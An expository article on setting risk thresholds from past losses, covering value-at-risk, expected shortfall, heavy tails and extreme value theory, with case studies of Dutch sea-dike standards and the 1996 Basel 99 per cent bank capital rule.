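# Setting AI risk thresholds from historical data and assumptions about extreme losses

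## How a risk threshold is derived from past losses

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity, beyond which someone must act. Coastal engineers, bank regulators, insurers and aircraft certifiers all use such limits. AI companies and some governments have begun to write similar limits for harms that AI might cause.

When there is a record of past losses, people usually derive a risk threshold by fitting a statistical model to those losses. But the harms that matter most tend to be larger than any in the record, so the model has to cover events that nobody has observed. The threshold therefore depends on an assumption about the tail, the part of a probability distribution that holds the rare, extreme outcomes. Most of the mathematics of tails comes from insurance and finance, where losses are frequent enough to count.

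### An estimate and a choice

To derive a risk threshold, an analyst usually collects past losses, fits a probability distribution to them, reads off the loss that corresponds to a chosen small probability, and compares that loss with what the institution can tolerate. *Testimony of Richard Bookstaber* (2009), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes a simplified version of what banks do. The bank looks up how each holding in its current portfolio moved on each of the past 250 trading days, about a year, and calculates what the whole portfolio would have gained or lost each day. It then ranks the days. The 25th worst gives the loss that the portfolio has a ten per cent chance of exceeding tomorrow, and fitting a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) to the 250 results smooths the figure. The bank's managers and regulators compare that loss with what the bank can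 bear.

These steps require an estimate of how likely a loss is, which later losses can prove wrong, and a choice about how likely it is allowed to be, which data cannot settle. *Bayesian Extreme Value Analysis of Stock Exchange Data* (2018) notes that South African insurance rules base the capital requirement on a 99.5 per cent level. The international bank capital rule of 1996 used 99 per cent, and the difference reflects how much safety the regulators wanted. *Extreme Value Theory as a Risk Management Tool* (Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky, 1999) describes how Swiss Bank Corporation sorted its credit losses into those it expected as a running cost of business, unusual ones that it should absorb in the normal course, and extreme ones that it had to be able to survive. Management decides where the boundaries between these categories lie and uses statistics to put a figure on each.

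A limit that looks strict can still protect poorly if the fitted curve underestimates the probability of extreme losses. If the estimate is 100 times too low, a limit of one in 10,000 gives no more safety than a correctly estimated limit of one in 100.

The same curve relating the size of a loss to its probability can also be used in either direction. A dike builder or a bank fixes the probability and calculates the size of the loss, which determines how high to build the dike or how much capital to hold. An aircraft regulator fixes the harm, such as a crash, and checks whether its probability is low enough.

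### Quantiles, return periods, value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Let $X$ be the loss over one period, such as a day or a year, with losses counted as positive numbers, and let $F(x) = P(X \le x)$ be its distribution function. The $p$-quantile is the value $x_p$ that the loss stays at or below with probability $p$, so that $F(x_p) = p$. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the financial name for the same thing:

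$$\mathrm{VaR}_p = F^{-1}(p).$$

A portfolio's daily value-at-risk at 99 per cent is therefore the loss that it exceeds, on average, on one day in a hundred.

Engineers and reinsurers prefer to express the probability as a waiting time. The return period of a loss is the average number of periods between occasions on which something exceeds it:

$$T = \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

On average, a daily loss exceeds the 99 per cent value-at-risk once in 100 days, and a yearly loss exceeds its 99.99 per cent quantile once in 10,000 years. The actual gaps between such losses vary. If years are independent, a 100-year event has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in a given century and about a 26 per cent chance of happening twice or more.

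Value-at-risk marks the edge of the bad outcomes and gives no information about how bad they get. Expected shortfall fills the gap by averaging the losses beyond the edge:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p = E\left[X \mid X > \mathrm{VaR}_p\right].$$

Two portfolios can have the same value-at-risk of 10 million dollars even if, on a typical day when losses exceed that amount, one loses 11 million and the other loses 50 million.

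### How fast the tail falls

The average of many independent quantities with finite variance tends towards a Gaussian distribution, by the central limit theorem. For that reason, Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, call the Gaussian a natural candidate for the centre of a distribution. In the tail, however, the Gaussian density falls in proportion to $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, so it shrinks by a larger factor with each further standard deviation from the mean. A loss more than four standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about one in 32,000. A loss more than eight above has a probability of about one in 1.6 quadrillion, so under a Gaussian distribution it would practically never occur.

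In a power law the tail falls much more slowly:

$$P(X > x) \approx A\,x^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $A$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the tail exponent, which determines how fast the probability of exceeding a loss falls as the loss grows. Doubling the loss divides this probability by $2^{\alpha}$, however large the loss already is, so an exponent of 3 means dividing by eight. With that exponent, a planner who underestimates the loss at a given probability by a factor of two also underestimates the probability of exceeding the true loss by a factor of eight.

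A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose extreme outcomes are far more likely than under a Gaussian with the same spread. Danielsson (2015), in *Financial Risk Forecasting*, considers that kind of wording too loose for mathematical use and gives a stricter condition, which requires the far tail to behave like a power law:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1-F(tx)}{1-F(t)} = x^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

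A power law gives extreme losses so much probability that its mean or variance can be infinite. If the law holds for all losses from $x_{\min}$ upwards, the mean is $\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,x_{\min}$ when the exponent $\alpha$ is greater than 1. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the integral that defines the mean diverges, so the mean is infinite. The variance, and therefore the standard deviation, is infinite when $\alpha$ is 2 or less. Embrechts and colleagues often find exponents between 1 and 2 for insurance losses, which give a finite mean and an infinite variance. Exponents between 2 and 5 are common for daily share returns.

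Any actual list of losses has a finite average, even if it comes from a distribution with an infinite mean. But Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the average of one sample from such a distribution is a poor guide to the average of the next, because a single enormous value occasionally dominates the sample. Newman puts the sizes of wars and of solar flares in this class. (Newman's exponents describe the density, so they are larger by one than the tail exponents used here.) The largest value in a sample of $n$ losses grows roughly as $n^{1/\alpha}$, so a record ten times longer has a maximum about twice as large when the tail exponent $\alpha$ is 3, and ten times as large when it is 1.

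One extreme year can greatly change the average of past losses. Embrechts and colleagues reproduce the yearly loss ratios of California's earthquake insurers, meaning claims as a percentage of premiums, from 1971 to 1993. The ratios averaged 13 over those 23 years, and the highest was 129.8. In 1994, the year of the January Northridge earthquake, the ratio was 2,272.7, which raises the average to 107. Averages and standard deviations correctly calculated from the earlier record would have been nearly worthless as a guide to 1994. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, argues more generally that most standard statistics come from theorems designed for thin tails, and that practitioners keep using them even after conceding that the tails are fat.

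The tail exponent also determines the size of expected shortfall, the average loss when losses exceed value-at-risk. Danielsson and Zhou (2016), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, prove that for a power law with tail exponent $\alpha$, the ratio of expected shortfall to value-at-risk approaches $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ further into the tail. This limit is 1.5 for an exponent of 3, 2 for an exponent of 2, and 11 for an exponent of 1.1. For a Gaussian, the ratio shrinks towards 1, so someone who assumes losses are Gaussian expects a loss that breaches an extreme limit to exceed it only slightly.

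### A worked example

If a portfolio's daily returns average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 per cent, its Gaussian value-at-risk at 99 per cent is that standard deviation multiplied by 2.33, the 99 per cent quantile of the standard bell curve, or 2.33 per cent. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but it has power-law tails with an exponent equal to its degrees of freedom. In its usual form it has a variance of 3, so dividing its quantiles by $\sqrt{3}$ gives it the same standard deviation as the Gaussian. This reduces its 99 per cent quantile from 4.54 to 2.62.

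The table also includes the double exponential distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, more slowly than a Gaussian's but faster than any power law's. All three distributions have a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and the entries show daily losses in per cent.

| Level | Return period | Gaussian | Double exponential | Student t (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 days | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1.36 |
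| 99% | 100 days | 2.33 | 2.77 | 2.62 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 days | 3.09 | 4.39 | 5.90 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 days | 3.72 | 6.02 | 12.8 |

The Student t is by far the most dangerous of the three distributions, yet it gives the smallest loss at the 95 per cent level. At 99 per cent its loss exceeds the Gaussian loss by less than a third of a percentage point, but at 99.99 per cent it is more than three times as large. The difference appears somewhat earlier in expected shortfall, which at 99 per cent is 2.67 per cent for the Gaussian and 4.04 per cent for the Student t, and at 99.99 per cent is about 4.0 per cent and 19 per cent.

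If losses follow a Student t distribution, a Gaussian model underestimates the frequency of extreme losses by more than the table suggests. A loss of 3.72 per cent happens about once a year, rather than once in 40 years of trading as the Gaussian model predicts. A loss of 12.8 per cent happens once in 40 years, although its Gaussian probability is about one in $10^{37}$ per day. The notorious 2007 remark about market moves of 25 standard deviations was based on this kind of calculation.

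A year of data would not show the analyst which curve is right just from the number of large losses. Over 250 days, the expected number of losses above 2.33 per cent is 2.5 under the Gaussian and 3.4 under the Student t. Chance alone moves the count by one or two, so a year with three such losses fits either curve. The year also has only a 2.5 per cent chance of containing the one-in-10,000-day loss. A careful statistician would probably still reject the Gaussian, because Student t returns cluster around zero and include a few days that are already too large for a Gaussian. But the statistician would not know which distribution to use instead, and the choice matters because the double exponential and the Student t nearly agree at 99 per cent but differ by a factor of two at 99.99 per cent. Heyde and Kou (2004), in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, found that exponential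 tails are surprisingly difficult to distinguish from power-law tails with the popular methods, and that doing so takes particularly large samples.

Even the 99 per cent level is hard to measure. Danielsson and Zhou drew ten million artificial samples from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and estimated value-at-risk from each by ranking the losses. With the true figure scaled to 100, 99 per cent of the estimates from 300 days of data fell between 65 and 216. The range was 84 to 123 with ten years of data and 92 to 109 with fifty. For expected shortfall from about one year of data, their summary for VoxEU gives a range of 48 to 272. These are best cases, because every artificial day was independent and came from the same distribution.

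### Extreme value theory

Ranking past losses cannot give a 99.99 per cent quantile from a year of data, because the worst of 250 days is only at about the 99.6 per cent level. Estimating a higher quantile requires fitting a curve to the losses, and the table shows how much the estimate depends on the curve chosen. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them, narrows the choice of curve.

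In an exercise from Embrechts and colleagues, an insurer has received 100 claims and believes that they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10,000 dollars. If the largest claim is 50,000 dollars, the insurer has no reason to doubt this belief, because the probability of a maximum at least that large is 49 per cent. If the largest is 100,000 dollars, the probability is under half of one per cent, and the insurer should look for another model. This calculation requires a specific distribution, whereas extreme value theory can describe the maximum when the distribution is unknown.

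Fisher and Tippett in 1928 and Gnedenko in 1943 proved the central result. Take the largest value in each of many equal blocks of data, such as the highest loss of each year, then shift and rescale these maxima. If their distribution settles down as the blocks grow, it can only settle to the form

$$H_\xi(x) = \exp\left\{-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

or, when $\xi = 0$, to $\exp\{-e^{-x}\}$. The shape parameter $\xi$ sorts the possibilities into three types:

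- Fréchet, with $\xi > 0$: the original losses have a power-law tail, with $\xi = 1/\alpha$.
- Gumbel, with $\xi = 0$: the tail falls faster than any power law, as in the exponential, Gaussian and lognormal distributions.
- Weibull, with $\xi < 0$: losses have an upper limit that they cannot pass.

The result is similar to the central limit theorem, but it applies to maxima instead of averages. It reduces the unknown shape of the tail to a single number. Applying it wastes data because it keeps only the largest observation from each block and discards the rest, including the second-worst day of a terrible year.

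Analysts therefore usually prefer a method that keeps every loss above some high level $u$. Statisticians call it peaks over threshold, where "threshold" means only the cut-off for the data and has nothing to do with what anyone tolerates. Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s that, as $u$ rises, the excesses over it approach a generalised Pareto distribution for the same broad class of losses:

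$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale parameter $\beta$ measures the typical size of an excess, and when $\xi$ is zero the right-hand side becomes $e^{-y/\beta}$. The shape parameter is the same one that governs the maxima, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) points out. If $N_u$ of the $n$ observations lie above $u$, inverting the formula gives

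$$\mathrm{VaR}_p = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{1-p}{N_u/n}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right], \qquad \mathrm{ES}_p = \frac{\mathrm{VaR}_p + \beta - \xi u}{1-\xi}.$$

The first formula holds for any $p$ beyond the level $u$, including levels far outside the record. The second holds only if $\xi$ is less than 1, because otherwise the average loss is infinite.

Embrechts and colleagues applied the method to 8,043 industrial fire insurance claims. Their estimates of $\xi$ lay between 0.7 and 0.9, which means a tail exponent between 1.1 and 1.4, not far above 1, where the mean becomes infinite. They estimated the 99.9 per cent quantile at 1,400 to 1,500 in the units of the data, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 500 to about 2,200. About eight claims in a sample of that size should exceed this quantile, so it lies within the range of the observed data, but the upper end of the interval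 was still more than four times the lower end.

A simulation by the same authors tests the method under fairer conditions. They generated 99,000 values from a model in which calm and turbulent periods alternate, as they do in markets, and fitted a power-law tail to the first 10,000. The fit predicted that about 14 of the remaining 89,000 values would exceed 10, and 16 did. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the first 10,000 would have predicted practically none. Extrapolation with the right kind of curve can therefore work well when the process that produces the losses stays the same, as it does by construction in this simulation.

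### When extrapolation is justified

The theorems assume that losses are independent of one another. Market losses are not, because bad days cluster, and neither are earthquake claims on an insurer whose customers all live on one fault line. Danielsson treats moderate dependence as a smaller problem than it might seem, because clustered data behave much like an independent sample with fewer observations. If every observation were entered twice, for example, the record would double in length but contain no more information, and the shape of the tail would not change. Dependence matters more to whoever has to survive the losses, because events with a return period of 100 days may then occur three times in a week.

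The analyst also needs enough observations in the tail, which depends on the cut-off $u$ where the tail is taken to begin. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that a low cut-off supplies more data, but the generalised Pareto form may not yet be accurate there. A high cut-off leaves too few points to fit. Embrechts and colleagues call the best cut-off difficult, if not impossible, to obtain. Danielsson reports that most people look at a graph for a region where the estimated exponent seems stable. His rule of thumb is to use the method only with at least 1,000 observations and for probabilities of 0.4 per cent or less. Charpentier and Flachaire are more cautious. They say real distributions follow a strict Pareto law only above perhaps the 99.9 per cent quantile, where daily data contain on average one observation every four years.

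Estimating extreme losses from only a few tail observations can produce very large errors. The standard error of an estimated tail exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of observations used. Suppose an analyst takes the worst 5 per cent of a year's trading days, which is 12 days, and estimates an exponent of 3, with a standard error of about 0.9. Exponents within one standard error of that estimate put the one-in-10,000-day loss anywhere from 5 to 18 times the loss at the 95 per cent level.

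A poor fitting method can distort estimates even when data are plentiful. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warns that least-squares fitting, a common choice, can give substantially inaccurate exponents and doesn't indicate whether the data follow a power law. Newman used least squares to fit a straight line to a logarithmic plot of a million artificial values with a true tail exponent of 1.5, and got 1.26. If losses followed a pure power law, that error would more than triple the estimated one-in-10,000 loss. The maximum likelihood formula gave almost exactly the true exponent.

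The hardest condition to meet is that the process generating the losses must not change. Bookstaber listed it among the assumptions behind value-at-risk, which treats tomorrow as a draw from the same distribution as the sample. Because extreme losses are scarce, the estimates need about fifty years of daily data to behave as large-sample theory predicts, according to Danielsson and Zhou. But users of these models typically work with one to five years, because new financial products and breaks in the market make older data less relevant. Bookstaber objected that long records blend periods that have little in common. If two assets moved together for half of the past and in opposite directions for the other half, the full record shows almost no correlation, which was true of neither half. An investor who relies on that figure will expect each asset to cushion losses on the other, but neither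 will if the two start moving together again.

For the same reason, Bookstaber doubted that heavier-tailed distributions would help much. They have more parameters to estimate, so they can go wrong in more ways, and a risk manager learns little from them beyond the fact that extreme events can occur. Bookstaber granted that value-at-risk measures risk reasonably well most of the time. For the times when it does not, Bookstaber recommended in the testimony studying how crises start and spread, and testing each bank's capital against scenarios based on that knowledge.

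## Dutch sea dikes: a flood level calculated from tide records

The Dutch government was among the first to set a limit on risk by extrapolating from a record of past extremes. Before 1953, Dutch engineers mostly built dikes about three feet higher than the highest flood yet observed, according to *Optimization of multiple storm surge risk mitigation strategies for an Island City* (2018).

In 1939 the engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder challenged that practice. He counted how often high tide at Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, had passed each level between 1888 and 1937. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the counts fell close to a straight line, with no sign of an upper limit. A government committee used this work to calculate that the sea would exceed 4.00 to 4.05 metres above the Dutch reference level (roughly mean sea level) once in 300 years on average. The highest flood on record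 at Hook of Holland was 3.28 metres. *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* (Voorendt, 2015) describes how the authorities knew that many dikes were too low and did too little about it.

On 1 February 1953 a storm raised the water at Hook of Holland to 3.85 metres, well above the previous record but within the committee's estimate. The sea broke through the dikes in 67 places, and 1,836 people died in the Netherlands. Less than three weeks later the government appointed the Delta Committee to prevent another such flood. The Delta Committee asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how high the sea might rise.

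### Fitting the tail

The Delta Committee (Deltacommissie, 1960) published the Centre's analysis of about 49,000 high tides from 1888 to 1956. A straight line through all of them would have fallen too steeply, making extreme floods look too rare, because the data include many summer tides, which are lower than winter ones and hardly ever produce the highest level of the year.

A meteorologist, C. J. van der Ham, therefore picked out the winter storms that had crossed the part of the North Sea from which nearly all the worst surges came. The statisticians kept only the highest tide from each storm, which also removed most of the dependence between successive tides. This left 332 values from 63 winters, and they fitted an exponential distribution to the 166 that reached 1.70 metres or more. The yearly probability that the sea exceeds a high level $h$, in metres, is then

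$$p(h) \approx 2.63\,e^{-2.97\,(h-1.70)}.$$

Every additional 78 centimetres of flood level divides the yearly probability by ten. A probability of one in 10,000 gives a level of 5.13 metres, which is 1.28 metres above the 1953 flood. The selection of storms greatly changed the estimate. For a level of 5 metres, the line through all the tides gives a yearly probability of about one in 140,000, and the line through the selected storms gives one in 6,700.

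With an exponential tail, a flood that breaks the record has the same chance of exceeding it by a given margin, however high the record is. The Deltacommissie put the chance that such a flood would exceed the record by at least half a metre at about 0.23, and warned against assuming that a flood worse than that of 1953 could only be slightly worse.

A lognormal curve fitted the data at least as well as the exponential and hardly differed from it up to 6 metres. The statisticians preferred the exponential because they had to estimate only one parameter for its slope, which left less room for arbitrary choices.

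### Van Dantzig's optimum

In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, the mathematician David van Dantzig (1956) looked for the dike height that minimized the total of building costs and expected flood costs, to settle which probability the government should accept.

He considered a polder, a piece of low-lying land enclosed by dikes, and assumed that damage is all or nothing. If the sea stays below the dike's critical height, there is no loss. If it rises higher, the flood destroys everything in the polder, worth $V$. Suppose that the sea exceeds the present height $H_0$ with a yearly probability $p_0$. With an exponential tail that falls at rate $\alpha$, raising the dike by $X$ metres reduces this probability to $p_0 e^{-\alpha X}$. The expected damage per year is that probability times $V$. Discounting at a yearly rate $r$ and adding up all future years gives

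$$L(X) = \frac{p_0 V e^{-\alpha X}}{r},$$

which is the sum that the state would have to set aside today to pay for all future floods. Building costs rise in a straight line, $I(X) = I_0 + kX$, where $I_0$ is the cost of starting work and $k$ the cost of each metre. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$k - \frac{\alpha p_0 V e^{-\alpha X}}{r} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad X^* = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\alpha p_0 V}{r k}.$$

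Below this height, another centimetre of dike saves more in expected damage than it costs. Above it, the centimetre costs more than it saves.

Van Dantzig then allowed for two trends. Wealth behind the dikes grows, so he subtracted its growth rate from the interest rate and discounted at the difference, $r'$. The dikes also sink relative to the sea by $\eta$ metres a year, which multiplies the flood probability by $e^{\alpha\eta t}$ after $t$ years, until engineers restore the lost height at intervals of $T$ years. Adding up the expected damage over the first interval, and then over all later ones, replaces $1/r$ in the formula by

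$$M = \frac{1-e^{-(r'-\alpha\eta)T}}{(r'-\alpha\eta)\,(1-e^{-r'T})}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad X^* = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\alpha p_0 V M}{k}.$$

Several of these quantities were poorly known, so he used the most unfavourable values that he considered realistic:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Present height $H_0$ | 4.25 m |
| Yearly probability of exceeding it, $p_0$ | 0.0038 |
| Rate of the exponential tail, $\alpha$ | 2.6 per metre |
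| Value of the goods, $V$ | 10 billion guilders, doubled to 20 billion |
| Cost of heightening, $k$ | 42 million guilders per metre |
| Discount rate after growth, $r'$ | 2 per cent a year |
| Sinking, $\eta$ | 1 cm a year |
| Interval between repairs, $T$ | 75 years |

With these figures $M$ is 122 years, and the expression inside the logarithm is about 574. Dividing its logarithm, 6.35, by 2.6 gives a heightening of 2.44 metres and a dike of 6.69 metres (Van Dantzig printed 6.73). Without the sinking, $M$ would be 50 years and the dike 6.35 metres. At the optimum the remaining expected damage is about 16 million guilders, compared with 9.3 billion if nobody raised the dikes. One more centimetre would cost 420,000 guilders and reduce the expected damage by the same amount. Van Dantzig thought it rather pessimistic to combine so many unfavourable values, and suggested roughly 6 metres as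 a sufficiently safe height.

He had doubled the value of the goods to allow for human lives, cultural losses and disruption from a flood. He wrote that no calculation could supply this factor and that the responsible authorities would have to choose it. The choice has a limited effect on the height, because the height depends on the logarithm of $V$, so doubling $V$ adds only 27 centimetres.

The tail has more influence because it determines both $\alpha$ and $p_0$. The Mathematical Centre later fitted two lines, one through all the tides and one through selected storms. Replacing van Dantzig's values with those from the first line, and keeping everything else the same, gives an optimal height of 5.30 metres, while using the second gives 6.14 metres.

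Van Dantzig also doubted whether expected damage was the right thing to minimise. An insurer with many similar risks can rely on averages, but a country has few risks comparable to a flood of this size. Losses might also grow faster than the flooded area, because a country that has lost much of its land has fewer resources to reclaim it. He saw no way to estimate the probability or cost of such a disaster, so he left it out of the formula.

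### The committee chooses 5 metres

The economic calculation for central Holland gave a design level of 6.00 metres, with a yearly probability of one in 125,000. The Delta Committee chose 5.00 metres, with a yearly probability of one in 10,000. According to Voorendt, its members thought that water slightly above the design level would not immediately cause a total loss, and they rejected the doubling meant to account for lives and other losses that have no price. Van Dantzig replied that the committee would one day regret such a low standard.

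The committee had also reached 5.00 metres by a second method. Its engineers started from the 1953 flood level of 3.85 metres and added the amounts by which worse conditions could have raised it: 44 centimetres for a higher spring tide, 30 for a less favourable storm track, 21 for a surge peaking at high tide, and 20 for resonance in the North Sea basin. The sum is exactly 5.00 metres, but studies by the Dutch meteorological institute showed that considerably higher surges were physically possible. The Mathematical Centre, whose own estimate was 5.13 metres, called the round figure "not entirely unacceptable", though on the low side.

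The committee also considered whether the country could afford the works, which it expected to cost 2.0 to 2.2 billion guilders over 20 to 25 years, or about half a per cent of national expenditure each year. It accepted a probability 2.5 times as high, one in 4,000, for the north and the south-west, where a flood would do less damage. Parliament wrote these standards into law in the Flood Defence Act of 1995, together with a standard of one in 1,250 for the upper rivers.

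A flood level expected to be exceeded "once in 10,000 years" has about a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in the coming century. The statisticians of the Deltacommissie complained that people hear the phrase as "for the first time in 10,000 years", which makes the limit sound stricter than it is. They added that, given the uncertainty in the curve, the chance of exceeding 5 metres in that century could be as high as 5 per cent.

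### Stretching a century to 10,000 years

The table shows how much estimates of the one-in-10,000-year level at Hook of Holland differ. All use the committee's data except the last, which Voorendt reproduces from a 2014 analysis by Henk Jan Verhagen of Delft University of Technology.

| Method | Level (m) |
|---|---|
| Exponential, all high tides | 4.38 |
| Exponential, selected storms of 1.70 m or more | 5.13 |
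| The same, with the cut-off between 1.50 and 2.60 m | 4.85 to 5.56 |
| Pearson curve, selected storms | 5.47 |
| Upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the 5.13 m estimate | 5.62 |
| Upper 99 per cent confidence limit for the 5.13 m estimate | 5.83 |
| Exponential, storm surges from 1863 to 2013 | 4.84 |

The Pearson curve belongs to a more flexible family, and here it gives higher flood levels. Verhagen's result suggests that the committee's figure has held up fairly well, but it is weak evidence about the most extreme floods, because 150 years of data have only a 1.5 per cent chance of including a one-in-10,000-year flood.

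Most of these estimates assume an exponential tail, and the uncertainty grows when the tail's shape also has to be estimated from the data. In *The reliability of extreme surge levels, estimated from observational records*, van den Brink, Können and Opsteegh of the Dutch meteorological institute used a climate model and a simple surge model to generate 5,336 years of storms at Delfzijl, a port in the north-east. They cut the series into 46 records of 116 years and fitted the general extreme value distribution, with its free shape parameter, to each. The estimated 10,000-year surges ranged from 4.5 to 17 metres, with a median of 8.5. These heights don't apply to Hook of Holland, where surges are different. But the records all came from the same simulated climate, so the spread shows how much an estimate can depend on which century the record covers.

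In *Uncertainties in extreme surge level estimates from observational records*, van den Brink, Können and Opsteegh report that a longer model simulation showed signs of a second population of very intense storms. A hundred-year record can never rule out these storms, however well a curve is fitted to it, so they advise treating a 10,000-year wind speed estimated from such a record as a lower limit. Van Dantzig had noticed in 1956 that the highest floods lay above Wemelsfelder's line, and suggested that a different type of storm might have caused them.

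Simulated weather can reduce the part of the uncertainty that comes from short records. Van den Brink (2005) reports that using an archive of seasonal forecasts instead of historical observations cut the statistical uncertainty in the estimate of the one-in-10,000 surge by a factor of four. But the estimate then depends on how well the forecasting model reproduces extreme storms.

### The standards since 2017

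The old standards limited only the probability of a water level. A dike can fail before the water reaches its top, for example when seepage washes sand out from under it, and the damage depends on what lies behind the dike. The potential damage had also grown. Voorendt gives the value of central Holland as 24 billion guilders in the committee's calculation and 290 billion euros in a 2005 estimate, about 27 times as much, without adjusting for inflation.

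Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, argued that van Dantzig's solution is wrong when the economy grows, because it returns the dikes to the same flood probability after each investment. If the land behind a dike becomes more valuable, a constant flood probability means a growing expected loss. Eijgenraam instead controls the expected yearly loss. Under some conditions the best policy keeps that loss within a fixed range, so the permitted flood probability must fall as wealth grows.

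Since January 2017 Dutch law has instead limited the probability of flooding itself, separately for each stretch of dike. Its first requirement is that, by 2050, nobody living behind the main dikes should have a yearly chance of more than one in 100,000 of dying in a flood. So where a flood would kill 1 per cent of the people, after allowing for evacuation, the probability of flooding may be at most one in 1,000 a year. The law sets stricter limits where a flood would cause great economic damage or kill many people at once. Most limits are between one in 300 and one in 100,000 a year.

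Engineers still need a distribution of extreme water levels to check whether a dike meets its standard, and rising seas make the old records less reliable for estimating it. *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017) describes Van Dantzig's method as starting from a fixed flood frequency and treating a rising sea as a loss of dike height. He assumed a relative sinking of about 0.7 metres per century and called the number very uncertain. With the tail fitted in 1960, a sea-level rise of 22 centimetres nearly doubles the probability of exceeding any high level, and a rise of 78 centimetres turns the 10,000-year flood into a 1,000-year flood, even if storms do not change. The smaller rise is the amount per century for which Verhagen corrected the tide data.

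## Bank trading losses: the 99 per cent rule of 1996

Bank regulators chose a loss that a bank is expected to exceed on one trading day in a hundred. Losses that large occur two or three times in an average year, so a supervisor can compare the estimate with actual results. This level is much less extreme than the once-in-10,000-years flood that Dutch engineers estimated from 63 winters of storms, which can't be checked within a lifetime.

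The rule came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (then spelled "Basle"), a group of central banks and supervisors from twelve countries. Its Capital Accord of 1988 set how much capital banks should hold in case borrowers did not repay, and in 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for losses from changes in market prices. Banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee agreed, on terms given in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996). A bank had to calculate value-at-risk every day, at the 99 per cent level, for a price movement over ten trading days, using at least one year of past data.

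The ten-day period accounted for losses that build up before a bank can sell. The minimum of one year of data was a compromise, because a shorter record might cover only a calm spell and give a very low figure, while a longer one responds slowly when markets change.

The capital requirement on day $t$ was

$$C_t = \max\left\{\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1},\ \frac{m}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\mathrm{VaR}_{t-i}\right\}, \qquad m \ge 3,$$

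where $\mathrm{VaR}_{t-i}$ is the ten-day figure calculated $i$ business days earlier and $m$ is a multiplier set by the supervisor. The second term normally decides the matter. Yesterday's figure takes over only if it is more than $m$ times the 60-day average.

### Two ways to calculate value-at-risk

The Committee left the choice of model to the banks, and most used historical simulation or the variance-covariance method. Linsmeier and Pearson (1996), in *Risk Measurement*, work through both for a very small portfolio. On 20 May 1996 a US company holds a single contract, under which it will pay 15 million dollars and receive 10 million pounds in 91 days. The contract's value in millions of dollars is

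$$V = S\,\frac{10}{1+r_{\mathrm{GBP}}\cdot 91/360} - \frac{15}{1+r_{\mathrm{USD}}\cdot 91/360},$$

where $S$ is the price of a pound in dollars and the two $r$'s are three-month interest rates. The pounds are worth 15.12 million dollars that day and the debt 14.80 million, so the contract is worth about 328,000 dollars.

Historical simulation, the method Bookstaber described, ranks what the current portfolio would have gained or lost on past days. Here the analyst recalculates $V$ with the percentage changes in the three rates on each of the past 100 trading days. The results run from a gain of 212,050 dollars to a loss of 143,207. The value-at-risk is the fifth-worst result, a loss of 97,230 dollars, at 95 per cent, and the worst result, a loss of 143,207 dollars, at the Committee's 99 per cent level. (A bank would have needed at least a year of data.) The method requires no assumption about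 the shape of the distribution, and it preserves any tendency of the rates to move together because it applies each day's three changes together.

The variance-covariance method replaces the record with a Gaussian distribution. The analyst first splits the contract into positions $X_i$ that each depend on one rate: a debt of 14.80 million dollars exposed to the dollar interest rate, and 15.12 million exposed to both the pound interest rate and the exchange rate, which therefore counts twice. Past data supply the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each position's return and the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between each pair. The variance of the whole portfolio is then

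$$\sigma_P^2 = \sum_i X_i^2\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} X_iX_j\,\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j.$$

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 52,500 dollars. Multiplying it by 1.65 gives a value-at-risk of 86,625 dollars at 95 per cent. Multiplying it by 2.33 gives about 122,000 dollars at 99 per cent, which is 15 per cent less than the historical figure.

The risk of a larger portfolio depends heavily on the correlations between its holdings. Two holdings that each have a standard deviation of 1 million dollars have a joint standard deviation of 2 million if they are perfectly correlated, 1.41 million if they are uncorrelated, and 0.63 million if their correlation is minus 0.8. The Committee had first proposed that banks add up their figures for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities, without allowing for the possibility that gains in one category could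 offset losses in another. After banks objected, it let them use the correlations in their data across all four categories.

Both methods have trouble estimating extreme losses. *The Cost of Conservatism* (Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries, 1998) compared them and a third method, which fits a power law to the tail of the distribution, on 500 random portfolios of seven US shares over 1,000 trading days from 1993 to 1996. The table gives the average number of exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded value-at-risk.

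| Level | Expected | Variance-covariance | Historical simulation | Fitted power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 52.5 | 43.2 | 43.1 |
| 99% | 10 | 16.3 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| 99.95% | 0.5 | 3.55 | 0 | 0.59 |

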